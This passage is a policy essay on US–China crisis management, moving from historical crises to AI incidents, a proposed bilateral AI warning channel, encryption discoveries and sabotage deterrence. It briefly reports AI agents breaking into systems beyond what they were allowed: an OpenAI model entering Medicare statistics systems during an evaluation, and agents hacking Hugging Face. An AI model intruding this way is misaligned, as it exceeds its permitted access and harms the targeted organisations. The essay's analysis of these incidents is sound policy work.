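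A secure leader can therefore accept a dull or slightly embarrassing settlement. A leader who expects to lose standing anyway may escalate, because escalation at least offers a chance of avoiding the loss. Kai He judges a leader's position by the severity of the crisis, the leader's authority at home and the pressure from abroad. The study covers eight crises between 1993 and 2012, with a shorter look at two in 2014:

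| Crisis | Main opponent | Was ownership of territory in dispute? | China's response, according to Kai He |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the cargo ship *Yinhe*, 1993 | United States | No | Full accommodation |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | United States and Taiwan | Yes | Military coercion |
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | United States | No | Diplomatic coercion |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | United States | No | Conditional accommodation |
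| Surveillance ship *Impeccable*, 2009 | United States | No | Conditional accommodation |
| Boat collision near the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, 2010 | Japan | Yes | Diplomatic coercion |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Philippines | Yes | Diplomatic coercion |
| Japan's purchase of disputed islands, 2012 | Japan | Yes | Diplomatic coercion |
| Oil rig near the Paracel Islands, 2014 | Vietnam | Yes | Relatively accommodating |
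| Interception of a P-8 patrol aircraft, 2014 | United States | No | Relatively accommodating |

Washington accused the ship *Yinhe* of carrying materials for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing allowed a full inspection, although it believed the Americans had no legal right to one.

Kai He uses the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision to argue against explanations based on fixed interests. Chinese citizens died in both crises, and both involved violations of Chinese sovereignty, yet Jiang chose coercion in 1999 and accommodation in 2001. But China's leaders thought the bombing was deliberate and the collision was an accident, and most governments would respond differently to an attack than to an accident.

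Most of these cases also fit a simple rule that China chooses coercion when ownership of territory is in dispute. It chose coercion in four of the five territorial crises and in only one of the other five. The exceptions are the embassy bombing and the oil rig. Kai He explains the oil rig by Xi's quick consolidation of power, the low severity of the crisis and manageable foreign pressure. That may be right, but a researcher who knows how a crisis ended and has three factors to weigh can usually find a combination that fits. Kai He similarly criticizes theories in which leaders use crises for political goals, and offers prospect theory as an alternative without claiming to have disproved the others.

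Kai He and Shuxian Luo have a more practical disagreement about what foreign pressure does. In Kai He's theory, it makes leaders feel they are losing, so they take more risks. Luo, in the volume by Holliday and colleagues, argues that at Scarborough Shoal Beijing weighed the harm from a backlash at home against the harm from criticism abroad, and escalated because the first was growing and the second looked small. More foreign pressure might have restrained China if Luo is right, but it might have made the standoff worse if Kai He is right.

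### Stronger and weaker opponents

Wang and Xu argue that American military superiority helps explain why none of the three Taiwan crises became a large war between China and the United States. This is a plausible reason for China to stop, but as Kai He says, it doesn't explain why the weaker country set off a crisis.

In the cases above, China chose coercion in two of six crises with the United States and in three of four with its neighbours. This suggests that Beijing pushes harder when it is the stronger side. The introduction to the volume by Holliday and colleagues similarly finds that Beijing may risk sharper escalation when the United States is not directly involved. But all four crises with neighbours were about territory, and only one of the six with the United States was, so these cases cannot show whether China pushed harder because its opponents were weaker or because it cared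 more about the territory.

Chinese military thinkers often reason as though China were the weaker side and conclude that it should reveal less about its forces. Johnston has pointed out to PLA officers that China is much stronger than most of its neighbours, so by the same logic it should be more open with them. On two occasions, fifteen years apart, officers replied that they had never thought about this. Chinese officers may therefore keep reasoning from weakness even after China has become the stronger side.

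### What leaders are told

According to *Bureaucracies at War*, by the Brown University political scientist Tyler Jost, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started since the Second World War. Jost's explanation is that officials often had information that could have prevented the mistake, but the leader never properly heard it.

Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, distinguishes three ways of organising advice. After the imagined collision between an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate, the Chinese navy and Foreign Ministry in an integrated system would both report to the leader and could challenge each other's evidence. In a fragmented system, their reports might not reach the leader. In a siloed system, the leader would hear from both, but neither would know what the other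 knew, so perhaps nobody would notice that the navy's story did not match the American account. Jost finds that China is more likely to miscalculate when its system is fragmented or siloed.

In Jost's account of China's 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, Mao expected that ambushing Soviet troops would make Moscow ease the tension. Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe and thought there might be better options than fighting, but the system kept their views from reaching Mao effectively. Culture could have shaped Mao's expectation, and poor advice could have left it unchallenged.

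Other countries have had the same problem. In 1961, India's defence advisers feared that the country could not hold the outposts it was setting up on the Chinese border. American war games predicted that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Jost's *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* uses worldwide data from 1946 to 2015 and finds that governments tend to do better in crises when officials take part in the leader's decisions.

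Leaders have a reason to keep officials out anyway, because officials with good information and regular access to the leader are also better able to obstruct or even remove the leader. Jost thinks leaders often accept worse advice in return for political safety.

Poor organisation inside a government can also garble the signals it sends. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) shows how this happened in India's negotiations with China in 1962. The receiver may then look for a hidden meaning in a message that was only confused.

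Jost's work helps explain delay and error better than it explains what leaders want. A well-informed leader may still decide to escalate.

### How much can texts and simulations show?

Chinese specialists took most of their crisis-management principles from American work. In the 2000s the PLA adopted the category of "non-war military actions", apparently inspired by the American term "military operations other than war". It put crisis management in this category, partly to separate limited uses of force from destroying an enemy in war. Johnston also cites a 2006 study from China's National Defense University that partly credits American research for Washington's relatively successful handling of crises in the 1990s.

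This is good evidence that culture does not stop Chinese specialists from understanding American ideas about crises or wanting to use them. It is weaker evidence about what leaders will do, because even American presidents break the rules, most of which American scholars wrote.

In the commentary by Hsiao and colleagues, Joel Wuthnow doubts that civilian scholars speak for senior PLA officers. He says the scholars' proposals for hotlines and unofficial talks appeal to Americans but are unlikely to have much influence in the Chinese bureaucracy without prior political agreement. Amanda Hsiao adds that the Chinese government had shown little interest in discussing crisis management with the Biden administration. Sungmin Cho is a little more hopeful, reasoning that the Party must at least tolerate the idea because the scholars' articles passed censorship. All three wrote when relations were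 especially bad, before the two militaries resumed regular talks.

The same caution should apply to aggressive texts. An official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations told Johnston that "creating inexorable momentum" is PLA language and top civilian leaders do not use it. But PLA officers write the operational plans those leaders would have to choose from, so the officers' books probably matter more than a civilian scholar's article.

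Simulations have a different problem, which is that the players may be performing for the other side. The American military paid for the simulations on which the Quincy Institute's manual is based, and the Chinese partner has links to the PLA. The Chinese players, who included retired officers, could expect American military intelligence to learn what they did, so they may have tried to make China look more reasonable, or more determined, than it would be in a real crisis. The Americans had similar reasons to perform for the Chinese.

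The simulations are also not fully independent of the historical research, since Swaine and Johnston worked on both. Many of the players probably knew the published case studies. A Chinese player who first asks who is to blame may be following a habit from government service, or asking what everyone in the room expects a Chinese leader to ask.

A player's behaviour in a crisis game is better evidence of what a leader assumes than of how a leader would act under pressure. Chinese players have distinguished between searching for a missing crew and recovering the crew's aircraft. A retired officer could well have learned that distinction in the PLA, and a serving officer may well share it. It is much harder to learn from a game whether a leader would fire first, because the player has no rivals waiting to take over and no subordinates hiding bad news.

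Kai He and Jost think these missing pressures matter most. Simulations therefore tend to make cultural differences look more important than they are, because players keep their habits of thought but don't face most of the political pressures of a real crisis. Adding Indian or French players would help show which of those habits are specifically Chinese.

### When the dispute is not about territory

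If the difference is cultural, it should appear in almost any dispute. The 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade offers some support for this, because Beijing moralised and demanded an apology even though no territory was in dispute. Neither China's growing power nor Xi's authority would change a cultural habit much.

If territory is the main cause, Beijing should be less ready to use force over trade or technology, including AI. The exception would be a dispute that China's leaders saw as a threat to sovereignty or the political system, which they also count as core interests. China's growing power could lead to more crises, as some Chinese specialists expect, because its interests are spreading to more places. Xi's concentration of authority would matter less, since Chinese leaders have cared about territory under both collective and one-man rule.

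Weakness would matter wherever China thought it was behind. China might therefore act like a strong country in a dispute with the Philippines but like a weak one in a dispute over a technology in which the United States leads. As China's power grows, its leaders could become either more relaxed or bolder. Xi's authority matters little here unless he judges China's strength differently from his advisers.

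Political survival would matter in any crisis that could damage the leader at home. Kai He concludes that a strong China need not be dangerous if its leaders are secure, and that a stagnant China might be more threatening than a rising one. On this view, Xi's dominance should make him cautious, at least until a succession struggle begins. Yet in August 2022, when Xi already had more influence over the military than any recent predecessor, the PLA held live-fire exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit. Kai He could reply that the crisis was severe enough to outweigh Xi's political security.

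Later that year, Cho suggested that Xi might feel insecure because of the economy, public anger over Covid restrictions and China's image abroad. Cho concluded that endless escalation with the United States was not in Xi's interest. Prospect theory suggests almost the opposite, that an insecure Xi would be more willing to gamble.

Problems with the advice leaders receive are the most likely to carry over from one kind of crisis to another, because leaders need accurate information in all of them. These problems could be worse in a technical dispute if the agencies involved had never worked together. Greater national power would not fix them, and it would make mistakes more damaging.

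One-man rule does not have to lead to blunders. Jost's *Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in Chinese Foreign Policy* (2021) finds that China's past miscalculations came from relations between leaders and their advisers rather than from a lack of political accountability. A dominant leader could still get good advice if officials could speak freely and share what they knew, but Xi's purges give them reasons not to. The purges may make Xi safer and so, if Kai He is right, less willing to gamble, but they may also leave him so badly informed that he takes a large risk without realising it.

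## What would count as an AI incident, and what have the two governments agreed?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces reportedly prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. According to CNN, which published the story on 18 September, the report was false and an AI chatbot had produced the error. Eight days later, Washington and Beijing announced that they would set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. By mid-November neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, so it is unclear whether a case like this one would qualify.

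### The ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest (cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the cargo was connected to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

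The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. People may doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the commanders received a document that looked like any other intelligence report. Aircraft took off and armed teams prepared to board. Officials halted the operation only when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, and the ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

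CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the armed teams. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, also had not replied to questions when the story broke, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the second claim is a guess about what would have happened next.

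The main Chinese account, Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), mostly repeats CNN. It adds that the supposed parts were bound for Iran, although The Straits Times says CNN did not specify the ship's destination. It also mentions social media users who thought the US military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis and who pointed out that American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons long before chatbots were in use.

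These users have a point, since Washington had also been wrong about the cargo of the *Yinhe* in 1993. But AI can produce such mistakes faster and make them easier to believe. The Quincy Institute warns that AI can give leaders false confidence in "data-driven" assessments and leave them less time to decide. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the US military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

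### Was it a crisis?

The episode was not a crisis, because a crisis requires a confrontation and there is no sign that China's leaders knew what was happening. For the Americans, it may have met two of the other conditions, since nuclear parts bound for a wartime enemy would threaten an important interest and a moving ship leaves little time to act. But it is unclear from the published accounts whether the president was involved or whether the commanders expected a fight with China.

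A boarding could have changed this within hours. If the armed team had climbed aboard and found ordinary machinery, China's leaders would have asked who was to blame and whether it was plausibly an accident. Washington would have answered that a chatbot had made a mistake, but many Chinese still do not believe its explanation of the Belgrade bombing.

The chatbot explanation might be easier to believe, since many people have seen a chatbot make something up. But it would not settle who was responsible, because an analyst had trusted the chatbot and officers had sent the boarding team. In March 2026, China's Defence Ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, had already warned that letting AI "affect war decisions" could undermine ethical restraints and accountability, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026).

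The boarding might have remained a near crisis if Washington had apologised quickly and nobody had been hurt, but it could have become a full crisis if the crew had resisted and someone had died. An AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does, is therefore different from a crisis, but it can start one. A warning line is most useful after an incident and before a crisis, while the other government is still working out what happened.

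### Two years of talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. They announced no joint measures.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle and gave neither government a way to check what the other was doing.

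The ship example shows a weakness in the principle. Humans were in control throughout. They wrote the question, sent the report and ordered the aircraft into the air, but they still nearly acted on a falsehood. Similarly, a president could personally decide to launch nuclear weapons based on a false warning that an AI system had written.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who manages China's economic policy, in New York. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

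The Chinese report of the meeting was much shorter on this subject. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes talks on trade, then says in one sentence that the two teams also discussed AI. It does not mention a notification system.

### What each government announced

Both governments announced the agreement on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement and says it gives few details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* compares the names.

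| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Warning line | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

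The two versions are very similar apart from the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" and had used it at the United Nations that month. When a reporter asked about the term, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said Beijing took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The spokesperson continued to say "artificial intelligence", did not confirm that Xi had agreed to the new term, and suggested that countries keep talking and look for consensus.

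The two governments let this difference pass, which is encouraging after the argument over "sorry" in 2001. Vague wording can help end a dispute, as it did then, but it is less helpful in a warning system, because the officials on duty need to know what the system covers.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. By that definition, a chatbot that misidentifies a cargo would not count, and either government could say it has no superintelligent models and so nothing to report. If Trump's term is only a new name for AI, the line covers a huge range of events, and officials would need some other way to pick out the important ones.

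The Chinese statement also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and prevention. Neither announcement explained how the memorandum would fit with the AI channel. An incident like the one with the ship could fall under both, and officials on each channel might assume that those on the other were handling it.

Washington has also limited how far the dialogue can go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not drift towards "global governance". That condition would allow a line for warnings, but probably not inspectors or binding limits on AI models.

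### What is still unsettled

The biggest gap is the threshold for sending a warning. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. That threshold depends on the consequences, but he did not say whose security has to be at risk. In November, he described a way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving "its" models, but did not say how bad an incident must be to count as serious.

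The word "its" is also ambiguous. Some developers, including several in China, publish their models so that anyone can download and run them. If a criminal in a third country used one of these Chinese models to attack an American hospital, Beijing could reasonably say that the model was no longer under Chinese control.

Someone also has to judge how serious an incident is. Unless the governments agree otherwise, this will be the government whose model misbehaved, since it usually hears about the incident first. But that government also has the most to gain from calling the incident minor, and the other government could not object to a decision it never heard about.

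The governments have not said who would staff the line. Economic officials led the September talks on both sides, but in a serious crisis the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission would probably take charge in Beijing. If a warning went to He Lifeng's staff, they would have to pass it to people who can reach the PLA, and Chinese agencies have often been slow to share information.

It is also unclear what should happen after a warning arrives. Suppose a Chinese duty officer receives a warning that an American model is out of control and may have entered the electricity grid. The officer could disconnect part of the grid, ask for details or alert the armed forces. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

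Some of this could come up at the next round of talks. Bessent expected the Americans to bring up two topics: safety checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. The second would extend the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons. China's public summary listed neither topic. The talks were due in November, but as of the 17th the governments had not announced a date.

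### Would either government report a break-in?

In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

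Neither target was Chinese. But suppose that similar agents had broken into a Chinese AI platform and a Chinese health database. The public descriptions of the channel give different answers about whether Washington should report them, or the incident with the ship:

| Case | Could threaten national security (Bessent, September) | Serious incident involving the sender's models (Bessent, November) | AI-related incident (Chinese statement) |
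|---|---|---|---|
| US forces nearly board a Chinese ship | Arguably | Unclear, since people acted on the model's answer | Yes |
| Hundreds of American agents hack a Chinese AI platform | Depends on who uses the platform | Probably | Yes |
| An American model enters a Chinese health database and takes no personal records | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |

The Chinese wording covers all three cases, but it would also cover a minor error by a customer-service chatbot, so it can't serve as a threshold by itself.

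Even if the threshold were clear, a warning would go out only if the company noticed the break-in and told its government, and officials then decided to tell the other country. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, doubts that the governments will use the system effectively. Lim and Kok point out that the plan leaves out the private sector, whose staff would often be the first to know.

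Washington would have a good reason to tell Beijing if an American AI model broke into a Chinese power company, because Beijing might otherwise take the break-in for spying. China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) is a reply to press reports that the Pentagon was talking with AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. If Chinese engineers then found an American model in their grid, they would probably assume it was part of this programme.

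But the warning would also be an admission, and Beijing could demand an apology and compensation. It would want to know how the agents got in, and a truthful answer might reveal a software flaw that American intelligence agencies wanted to keep using. If the agents had done no damage and left no obvious traces, some officials would argue for saying nothing.

Beijing would have its own reasons to keep quiet. A Chinese company might hesitate to tell officials that its agents had broken into an American water utility, and the officials might hesitate to tell their superiors. PLA specialists tend to think that a victim can rarely identify an attacker, so silence could look safe. An honest report might not help much. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. A Chinese official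 who reported an accident would have to expect a similar accusation.

The two governments may also disagree about what is serious. The Quincy Institute's simulations suggest that Chinese leaders might not understand how alarming it is to spy through computer networks or place cyber tools inside American infrastructure during a crisis. If so, Beijing might consider an intrusion too routine to count as an incident, while Washington would see it as preparation for an attack.

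Each government would probably be most willing to warn the other while the agents were still active and the other side could help stop them. It might also give a warning if the other side was about to find out anyway. A small break-in that had already ended would be much easier to hide.

This suggests that control is a better first test than damage, which nobody can measure in the first hour. Officials could ask whether the developer still controls the system. An engineer can often answer that quickly, and the answer doesn't require anyone to accept blame. The test would miss the case of the ship, though, because the chatbot was never out of control.

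### How delay, blame and suspension would affect the line

A written warning has an advantage over a phone call between presidents because the recipient does not have to say anything of substance. Chinese leaders could read it before they had agreed on who was at fault. Sending one would be harder for them because they would first have to establish the facts and decide what to admit, so the line may work better for American warnings than for Chinese ones, at least at first.

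The Americans could still take silence as hostility, as they did in 1999 and 2001. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that the recipient will always acknowledge receipt, and that doing so expresses no opinion about the incident. A junior official could then answer within minutes without any political risk.

Blame would be easier to keep out of a standard form than out of a letter that diplomats write during an emergency. American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks have already discussed such a form for military accidents. A government could use a version for AI to report which system is involved, when the problem began, whether the system is still running and what it may have reached. The form would leave out whose fault the incident was, which leaders would probably argue about later.

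Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the system could become the first US–China mechanism built specifically for AI crises. In his view, the two governments need only accept that both are vulnerable, and don't have to trust each other first. He recommends naming contact points, classifying incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

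Suspension is a more serious danger, since both governments have cut off talks in protest before. The AI dialogue took shape alongside trade negotiations, and in September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, either government might cancel the next AI meeting. The warning line should be separate from the dialogue and have its own staff, so that the line would stay open even if a meeting were cancelled.

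### Proposed remedies

The Quincy Institute did not design its proposals for AI, but most could be adapted. It wants the two governments to endorse a set of guidelines after discussing which crises are most likely, what would make them worse and what would defuse them. Unofficial talks on AI could begin with the break-ins and the ship. Each side could separately write down which cases it would report, and the two could then compare answers. The differences would show where they most need a definition.

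The guideline to answer moves in kind would need changing, because it makes sense only when a government has chosen its move. If an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese network by accident and China answered in kind, China would be deliberately intruding into an American network. Washington would see this as the first hostile act.

Under the Quincy Institute's two-tier dialogue, senior officials could argue about chip controls and the copying of models while a lower-level group wrote the warning form and staffed the line. Bessent's agenda puts pre-release safety checks and incident alerts into the same talks, so a dispute over the checks could delay the alerts. The institute says Washington could set up the two tiers on its own side without waiting for Beijing.

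The "non-conversation" channel would help with questions the governments can't answer on a form. If American forces had boarded the ship, a trusted former official could have told a Chinese counterpart privately that the intelligence was wrong and that the White House was embarrassed. Many former officials who took part in past crises have strongly recommended such a channel. But most of them know more about warships and diplomacy than about AI, so each side might need to include an engineer.

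The same is true of another proposal, a standing group of trained crisis managers who would advise American leaders. The group would nominally report to the National Security Council's senior director for Asia in normal times, and to the national security adviser or a deputy during a crisis. For an AI incident, its members would also need to know how a model can fail. Otherwise they would depend on the model's developer, which may want to protect its reputation.

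The easiest remedy is routine contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages around the clock. A daily test on the AI line would show that it worked and that someone was reading it. It would also give Chinese duty officers standing permission to reply, so they would not have to seek it during an emergency.

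## How would the two approaches shape a crisis over an AI breakthrough?

A crisis over an AI breakthrough would begin when one government came to believe that the other had, or would soon have, an AI capability that threatened its security. This could happen without an accident like the 2001 aircraft collision. For example, engineers at a private company might get a surprising test result, and the rival government might hear about it months later from a spy.

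The government that was behind in AI would probably see a crisis first, and the one that was ahead might not see one at all. Whichever government was behind would also have more reason to argue about blame and principle, which would blur the usual contrast between the two countries. Beijing would probably still be slow to reply, whether it was ahead or behind.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

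In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that their AI was making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, which keeps messages and bank transfers secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

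On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged organisations to move quickly to newer encryption. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, but kept their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

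To Beijing, this would look much like the case described above. American companies had found something that might one day expose Chinese secrets, and the US government had known about the work for months. When the two governments announced plans for the AI incident channel that September, some American officials had probably already heard about the finding. But no model had escaped or done any damage, so the channel probably wouldn't have covered it. It isn't publicly known whether Washington told Beijing privately.

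China's government does not seem to have responded publicly by 7 December. Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) gave a factual account of the American warning. Hu Dingkun's *今日视点丨针对近期AI进展对加密技术的可能影响，美政企两界密集发声* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, noted that the American agencies had written "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. Hu inferred that several companies had found something, and that their results probably went beyond Anthropic's 30 November paper on quantum computers.

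Hu was right that there was more than one discovery, and the article accused nobody. But American officials probably did not intend their plural nouns as a message to China. When a government explains little, foreign readers look for meaning in whatever it does say, and they sometimes guess wrong.

The calm reaction is mildly encouraging. Washington had said it saw no immediate and widespread threat, and it recommended a remedy that organisations in other countries could also use. But a few days of press coverage is weak evidence, and Beijing may have said much more in private.

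### Would Beijing call it a core interest?

The label would matter because some PLA specialists think the ordinary principles of crisis management stop applying once core interests are in danger.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote about AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks, the first being that AI was "directly threatening our political security". He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

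Chen's remarks do not show that Beijing already sees American AI as a threat to Party rule. His comments on political security were about people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He brought up the American models when he discussed hacking, which he said posed serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He did not say that an American lead was itself a threat to the political system.

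Other evidence suggests unease in China about being shut out. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that China privately feared the model, which it could not access. The Quincy Institute reports that many Chinese also seem to believe the United States is a declining power determined to keep its dominance by holding back China's development. People who believe this will find it hard to see an American breakthrough as merely commercial.

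Whether Beijing would see an AI breakthrough as a threat to its core interests would probably depend on what the new capability could do. Beijing is extremely sensitive to anything that appears to threaten its nuclear deterrent, including attacks on command and communications. A model that could cut China's leaders off from their missiles would almost certainly count as such a threat, while one that only wrote better software probably would not. General hacking ability is harder to classify. Johnston found that Chinese crisis specialists list imbalances in new military capabilities, including cyber weapons, as a cause of crises, but this does not necessarily mean that they see those imbalances as threats to core interests.

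### Would Washington notice?

If the United States were ahead, American leaders would probably not see a crisis at first, because nothing would threaten them. In 2026 they did treat the encryption results as dangerous, but they worried about vulnerable American systems and Chinese theft. Published accounts mention no attempt to reassure Beijing.

American officials might also underestimate how threatening their ordinary policies look from China. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's efforts to lead in AI, without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he put Clayton in charge. An American might see this as another Washington committee, but a Chinese analyst would see the head of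 American intelligence running a campaign for AI dominance.

Washington would not see a crisis until Beijing reacted to the breakthrough, while Beijing would see the breakthrough itself as the start of the crisis. Each government would therefore believe that the other had started it. Chinese leaders tend to ask first who is to blame, and that question would have no answer that both governments could accept.

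### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep any country from trying to dominate through AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the AI data company Scale AI.

They begin with a country racing to build superintelligence. If it loses control of its AI, it endangers everyone. If it keeps control, it might gain what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by locating every rival submarine or building a missile defence that no rival could get through. Either way, other countries would have a strong reason to stop the project.

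They would also have the means, since they could secretly interfere with the model's training, attack the project through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government knows this, none will dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

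*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that compares racing with cooperation, partly supports this idea. If both countries fear sabotage, both slow down, whereas in a race each speeds up to stay ahead. But the paper argues that sabotage is unlikely to remain easy, because a large government-backed project could become very hard to hack and AI-driven surveillance could make it hard to infiltrate. The only threat left would be a missile strike on a data centre, and the paper argues that relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable.

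The proposal also depends on both governments interpreting signals the same way. The victim of a nuclear attack at least knows that something has happened. But an AI training run can fail because of a programming error, a bad batch of chips or a foreign agent, and the engineers may not know which. If they blame a programming error, they will try to fix it and run the training again. Sabotage deters only if the victim recognises it, knows who did it and understands what would make it stop, but covert sabotage is designed to hide most of this information.

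The problem is worse because PLA writings treat attacks on information systems as a way to signal resolve. A Chinese planner might therefore see sabotage as a stage in bargaining, while American officials might see it as the start of a war. PLA specialists also often expect to stay anonymous, and anonymous sabotage may delay a project but cannot deter anyone from starting the next one.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They want governments to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, allow some transparency into data centres and build those centres far from cities. They describe preparing a cyberattack on a data centre as a well-defined technical task, but setting thresholds and signalling intent as an open-ended problem. That distinction seems right, and it means the political half of their proposal has yet to be worked out.

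A threat made before a country starts its project is deterrence, but once the model exists, the threat becomes compellence, which is much harder for that country to accept. Foreign intelligence agencies will often learn of a breakthrough only after it has happened.

The United States has reasoned this way about China before. The proposal mentions that in the early 1960s Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The proposal also aims to keep the Western world at the forefront, so Chinese leaders might see it as a demand that they accept second place.

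### An invented crisis in March 2028

Suppose a fictional American company, Alder, builds a model that is unusually good at breaking into military networks. The evidence for how the United States and China would react comes mostly from simulations and from past confrontations over ships, aircraft and a bombed embassy, so it is weaker for a dispute about software.

On 1 March, Chinese intelligence steals an internal report from Alder. The report describes a test in which the model took over a copy of a military communications network in nine hours. It does not say whose network the copy resembled.

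Chinese leaders would probably fear that Washington could soon cut them off from their nuclear forces, and they might feel they had to act quickly. The Quincy Institute finds that some Chinese fear the United States will close off their options before or during a crisis, which makes doing nothing seem worse than resisting. In Washington, the few officials who knew about the test would see a responsible company checking a model before release. They might already have asked Alder to hold the model back, as officials asked companies to pause their encryption work in 2026.

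Beijing has the most urgent question, but it cannot ask about the report without admitting to stealing it. Alder then finds the break-in, so Washington makes the first call on 3 March to complain about the theft and propose a conversation between the presidents.

American officials would find the theft a familiar problem. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Chinese officials who took the call would not yet know their leaders' position and would say as little as possible. Americans took such silence as hostility in 1999 and 2001, and here they could easily take it as guilt. Beijing might think Washington was complaining about a stolen document to avoid discussing what was in it.

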